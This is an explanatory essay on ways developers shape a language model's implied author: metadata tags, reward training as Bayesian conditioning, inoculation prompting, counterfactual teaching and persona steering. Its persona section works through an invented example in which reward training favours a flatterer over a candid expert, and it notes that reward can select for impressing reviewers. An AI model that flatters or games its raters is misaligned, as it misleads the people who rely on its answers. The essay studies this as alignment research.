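A user can only add text to the context, and the model then infers the author from it. Developers can also label training documents, reward some outputs over others, change what the model learns from its own actions, or alter its internal activity while it runs. These methods can come closer than a prompt to the intervention do(author = expert), but each sets something slightly different from the author.

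### Tags that were always true in training

A metadata tag is stronger evidence than the word "expert" because the developer, rather than the document's author, adds it to every training document, for example by copying the document's web address. The model learns to rely on such tags, so it also relies on one that a user supplies later, even though the new text didn't come from the site in the tag. The tag is still an observation conditional, so the model has to infer the author from it.

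Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. For the first 90% of training, every document began with the domain name of its website. The last 10% left out the domain names so that the model would also work without them. The model averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained normally, and matched a model trained normally on 240 billion tokens.

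That gain doesn't show that a tag selects a better author, because the tests contained no tags. Replacing each domain name with a random string during training worked equally well, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source. Measuring the effect of the tag itself requires testing the same model with and without it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) makes this comparison for three kinds of tag, using 1.5-billion-parameter models and nine tests.

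| Model | Tag supplied at use | Without the tag | With the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, normal training | Web address | 55.7% | 55.8% |
| Gao and colleagues, trained with tags | Web address | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, trained with addresses | Web address | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| Fan and colleagues, trained with topics and formats | Matching topic and format | 46.7% | 47.5% |
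| Fan and colleagues, trained with quality scores | Highest score | 46.6% | 47.0% |

All of these gains are below one percentage point. Gao and colleagues used up to 1,000 questions per test, or about 10,000 in total. If the tag changed whether the answer was right on 14% of those questions, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, so their gain of 0.5 points could be due to chance.

The quality score comes closest to a label for a capable author, although it was a classifier's rating of how educational a page was. Nearly all of its gain came from one test of common sense, where tagging with the highest score raised accuracy from 41.0% to 44.3%. A normally trained model scored 45.1% there, so the tag mostly recovered accuracy that the model trained with tags had lost when tested without them.

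Tags had larger effects when the prompt contained no solved examples. On common-sense questions, the model of Gao and colleagues scored 54.7% with no web address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an image board known for offensive posts. Across four tests, the trivia address raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average and the 4chan address lowered it by 1.7. So a label that was reliable in training can raise accuracy, although "expert" mostly did not in post-trained models. But the trivia address also indicates that the text is a quiz. Solved examples give the same information, which may be why the address added so little to prompts that included them.

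### When training with tags backfires

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied the downside of relying on tags. They generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. A tag could reveal some or all of the choices, and half the training sentences had no tag. The models then had to complete untagged sentences.

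| Choices revealed by training tags | Correct after 5 tokens | Correct after 10 tokens | Correct after 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0% | 74.0% | 82.4% |

This may be because a model that is usually given the source gets less practice at inferring it from a few words. After five tokens, probes of the models' internal states identified the grammar much better in the model trained without tags than in those trained with three or five choices revealed, where they did no better than chance. The models trained with these tags predicted the text considerably better when the tag was present than when it was missing.

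The results on real text are also mixed. Fan and colleagues found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topics did not. They could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' exact recipe, though they used different data and a different test program. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality scores and topics do speed up training if they are fine-grained enough. Developers of large models have started using such tags anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that its model's pretraining documents began with their content type, language, domain and source.

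Users can also strengthen a tag. Fan and colleagues sample the next token from

P(next | context) × [P(next | tag, context) / P(next | context)]^γ

rescaled to sum to 1. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and a larger γ exaggerates whatever the tag changes. By Bayes' rule, this amounts to counting the same evidence γ times. In the earlier example, the label "expert" raised the chance of an expert from 10% to 40%. Counting it twice would raise the chance to 80%, although the user has learned nothing new. A forger who carries the label more often than real experts do would gain even more from the repetition.

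### Earlier tags for correctness and preference

DeepMind's AlphaCode used tags for correctness, which matters more than a text's source website. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes fine-tuning the model on both correct and incorrect entries to programming contests, with a label above each problem stating whether the entry was correct. For new problems, the prompt always included "CORRECT SOLUTION". This resembles asking for a high return in a decision problem, except that a program's correctness doesn't depend on luck.

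Adding the tag raised the share of problems solved from 6.8% to 10.6% when the system chose ten entries from 1,000 attempts. With a million attempts, the share rose only from 22.4% to 23.2%, which is within the margin of error. The same step also added a second training task, predicting whether an entry was correct, so the tag may account for only part of the gain. The change seems to have made correct programs more common among the samples without enabling the system to solve many new problems.

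AlphaCode's other tags changed how the model solved problems. On one problem about prime numbers, the tag "number theory" produced 29 correct programs in about 2,000 attempts, and "brute force" produced nine.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier for offensive language to tag individual sentences as good or bad. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on both kinds, then prompted it for good text. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. Because the same classifier assigned the tags and scored the output, the result shows that the model learned to produce text the classifier accepts. The training greatly changed how the model wrote, and the model did about as well as a normal one on other tasks.

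### A label outside the text

An ordinary tag is part of the context, and later text can weaken its influence. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to infer the source, and a few informal sentences may be enough to move it into "Reddit mode". If the source is supplied as a reliable input, the prediction no longer depends on the model's own guess about the source.

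They therefore built a model with three billion parameters and a separate channel for labels, which the text cannot alter. The labels are 844 groups of features identified in the training text from another language model's internal activity. Each label describes the next passage of about 256 tokens, and the user can change it for each passage.

This method comes closer to an intervention (the do operator) than a tag in the prompt does, because the text the model writes can't change the setting. But the labels describe the coming text rather than its author, and the text still influences anything they leave open. For example, if a label made an expert author only 40% likely, a mistake in the text could lower that probability.

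Castillo and colleagues tested whether a requested concept appeared in the answers, but not whether the answers became more capable. Their model did slightly worse on most ability tests than Pythia, a comparable model with normal training. On MMLU, for example, it scored 35.0%, compared with 38.6% for Pythia. They attribute the lower scores to repeating the training data nearly ten times.

### Reward training as conditioning

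Tags require a developer to label the training data in advance, whereas rewards can select for a property afterwards, even one that no prompt can express, such as whether a person will approve of the finished text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains when training with rewards amounts to conditioning. A model trained only to maximise reward would, at the optimum, always write the single text with the highest reward. Developers therefore often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to β times the KL divergence (relative entropy) between the two models.

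Let P be the trained model, P_base the original one and *r*(*x*) the reward for text *x*. The formula given earlier for the best possible model, with its constant written out, is

P*(*x*) = P_base(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With natural logarithms, the training objective is

J(P) = Σₓ P(*x*) × *r*(*x*) − β × Σₓ P(*x*) × ln [P(*x*) / P_base(*x*)]

= −β × Σₓ P(*x*) × ln [P(*x*) / (P_base(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β))]

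= β × ln Z − β × D(P‖P*)

The first term of the last line doesn't depend on P. The relative entropy D is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible model is P*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it is mathematically the standard argument for variational inference, a method of approximating a Bayesian posterior.

The smaller β is, the stronger the evidence the reward provides. Real training only approximates P*. Hubinger and colleagues add that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training early, when both end at the same distance from the original model.

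### Selecting a persona

The formula also describes how reward can select an author. Reward multiplies each author's probability by the average of exp(*r*/β) over the texts that author would write. It also makes the better-rated texts within each author's work more likely. Post-training would therefore both select a character and refine it, as Marks and colleagues propose in their account of the assistant as a persona.

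Suppose (with invented numbers) that a text earns a reward of 1 if a rater approves of it and 0 otherwise, and that β is 1/4.

| Author | Share before | Approved before | Share after | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid expert | 10% | 80% | 19.1% | 99.5% |
| Flatterer | 10% | 90% | 21.4% | 99.8% |
| Anyone else | 80% | 30% | 59.5% | 95.9% |

Overall approval rises from 41% to 97%, mostly because ordinary authors now write what raters like. The candid expert becomes more likely, but the flatterer gains slightly more. If one author had to answer ten questions and earned a reward for each approval, selection would be much stronger. The flatterer's share would rise to 76%, the expert's to 24%, and the others would almost disappear. A network with a single default character for all its conversations may behave more like this second case.

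The same reward can be consistent with several explanations. Jermyn illustrates this with a model rewarded for cheerful text. The model might in effect infer that people are kinder than its training data suggested, or that the law restricts which texts anyone may record. Both explain the cheerful text equally well, but stories about strangers helping each other should become more common under the first explanation and might become rarer under the second. Nobody yet has a reliable way to predict which explanation a given network will adopt, so a reward for research that reviewers admire could select an excellent researcher or someone good at impressing reviewers.

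### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to control this inference by supplying an explanation during training. Tan et al. and Wichers et al. proposed it separately in 2025. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model French from examples that are also playful. The developer adds a request for a playful answer to each training prompt, then leaves it out when the model is in use. The request explains the playfulness, so the examples are no longer evidence that the assistant is playful by nature. The developer hopes the model will learn to use French generally but to be playful only when asked.

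Critics objected in 2026 that part of the effect may have a simpler cause. When every training example contains the same sentence, a model can learn to show all the new behaviour only when that sentence is present. Leaving the sentence out then suppresses everything the model learned, whether or not it explained anything. The critics call this conditionalization and tested for it by repeating or extending seven earlier experiments.

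In the example with French, the fixed request suppressed French as well as playfulness. Training with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about bismuth, also suppressed some of the new behaviour. When the critics varied the wording of the request thousands of times, most of the French returned and playfulness rose only slightly. This favours the method, because it suggests that the request's meaning was partly responsible for suppressing playfulness. But in most of the other experiments, varied wording brought back the unwanted behaviour too.

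Another problem was that some of the requests asked for exactly the behaviour in the data, so the model already behaved as the examples required and had little left to learn. The critics accept that inoculation can work but could not determine how much of the published effect it explains. Most of their results come from a single training run on a small model, and in one experiment irrelevant sentences strengthened the new behaviour instead.

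The objection applies to any attempt to set an author by fine-tuning. A model trained on expert answers that all follow the same instruction may have learned to write as an expert only when given that instruction, so a fair test has to vary or remove it.

### Teaching a model that its own actions are not evidence

A model can also drift away from the intended author because it treats its own sentences as evidence. Ortega and colleagues propose a training signal to prevent this, which they call counterfactual teaching. In the game with the prize and the frog, it works as follows:

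1. The expert learns where the prize is, and the model doesn't.
2. The model gives each box a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities.
3. The expert names the box they would have opened, and the model incurs a loss that depends on the probability it gave that box.
4. The game continues with the model's choice, and the model has to predict what is in the box.

The model's choice is unrelated to the prize's position, so the box it picks contains a frog in half the games. After enough games, the model predicts a prize with probability 1/2, as it should under do(*a*). The loss penalises it for giving the expert's box a low probability, but not for choosing a different box. With enough training and a flexible enough network, its predictions converge on those obtained by treating its past actions as interventions and everything else as observations.

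Recorded games cannot provide this signal. If the model picks box 1 but the recorded expert opened box 2, the record doesn't show what would have followed the model's choice. Switching to a record in which the expert opened box 1 would bring back the delusion, because that expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues stress that even unlimited records would not solve this, and in 2021 they described learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem.

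The text on the internet consists of such records. For counterfactual teaching in language, an expert would have to read each of the model's unfinished answers and supply the next word they would have written. In an older method called DAgger, an expert gives similar corrections, but the purpose is to give the model practice in situations the expert would never have got into. That benefit shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the delusion remains even with perfect prediction.

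Counterfactual teaching would stop a model from treating its own guesses as facts or its own mistakes as evidence of a weak author, but it would not make the author an expert.

### Steering a persona

Activation steering acts directly on the model's estimate of the author, if the model has one. In chess, adding a skill vector restored much of the strength a model had lost after random opening moves. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers working with Anthropic, applied the idea to character traits in small chat models. Given a description of a trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to invent facts, its program writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. It then collects the model's answers under both sets of instructions and subtracts the average internal state for one set from the average for the other.

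Adding the resulting vector made the models show the trait. Subtracting it reduced the trait but also lowered accuracy on MMLU, so the vector affected ability as well as manner. The researchers got better results by adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. This put less pressure on the model to learn the trait, and the model kept more of its general ability. The method is close to inoculation prompting, but uses a vector instead of a request for the trait.

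Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped the internal states of three open models while they played 275 roles. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the normal assistant. Pushing a model away from the assistant end of this axis made it more willing to adopt another identity, and a strong push often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Keeping the model's activity within its usual range along the axis reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a role, with little loss of ability. Base models had a similar axis, with helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches towards the assistant end. This supports the view that post-training selects a character from material the base model already contains.

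Neither study aimed to make a model more capable than its normal assistant. Steering can also make a language model's answers worse. Castillo and colleagues found that steering vectors could make Pythia express a requested concept nearly as strongly as their own model did, but only at settings where the quality of Pythia's answers had collapsed. They also cite AxBench, in which steering vectors did poorly compared with plain prompts and fine-tuning. However, a concept such as a topic differs from a trait of the author, and steering for honesty has recently worked better than these results would suggest.

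### An intervention on the model

When a developer edits the model's estimate of the author, the context no longer determines that estimate, but the estimate still affects the next word. This is an intervention in the causal sense, and it avoids the problem that a description might fit a forger better than an expert. But it sets a variable inside the model and doesn't change the people who wrote the training data or what the model learned from their work.

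The model therefore continues with the kind of text that accompanied such an estimate in training, including features that were only correlated with expertise. In the earlier example of two forums, subtracting the average state for other people's answers from the average for experts' answers would give a vector that reflects both expertise and the research forum. The vector might make the model write as if every question were unsolved. Comparing answers to the same questions would remove much of this confounding, as the back-door formula does, but it would still require a reliable record of who the experts were.

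The edit also can't supply facts the model lacks, such as the date of the obscure treaty in the earlier example, because a vector computed from other people's answers to other questions doesn't contain that date. Training can add the date if the data includes it, and a reward can train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Those changes give the model new information or a different incentive, which is more than a change of author.

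The extreme case is an unsolved problem such as alignment. Suppose a developer found the direction that represents an author who has solved it, and set that direction to its maximum. No such author wrote any of the training documents, so the network would have to extrapolate from authors who had solved other problems. The edit could bring out relevant ability that the model doesn't normally use, but the model would still have to work out the solution itself. If it couldn't, it would write as confidently as someone who had.
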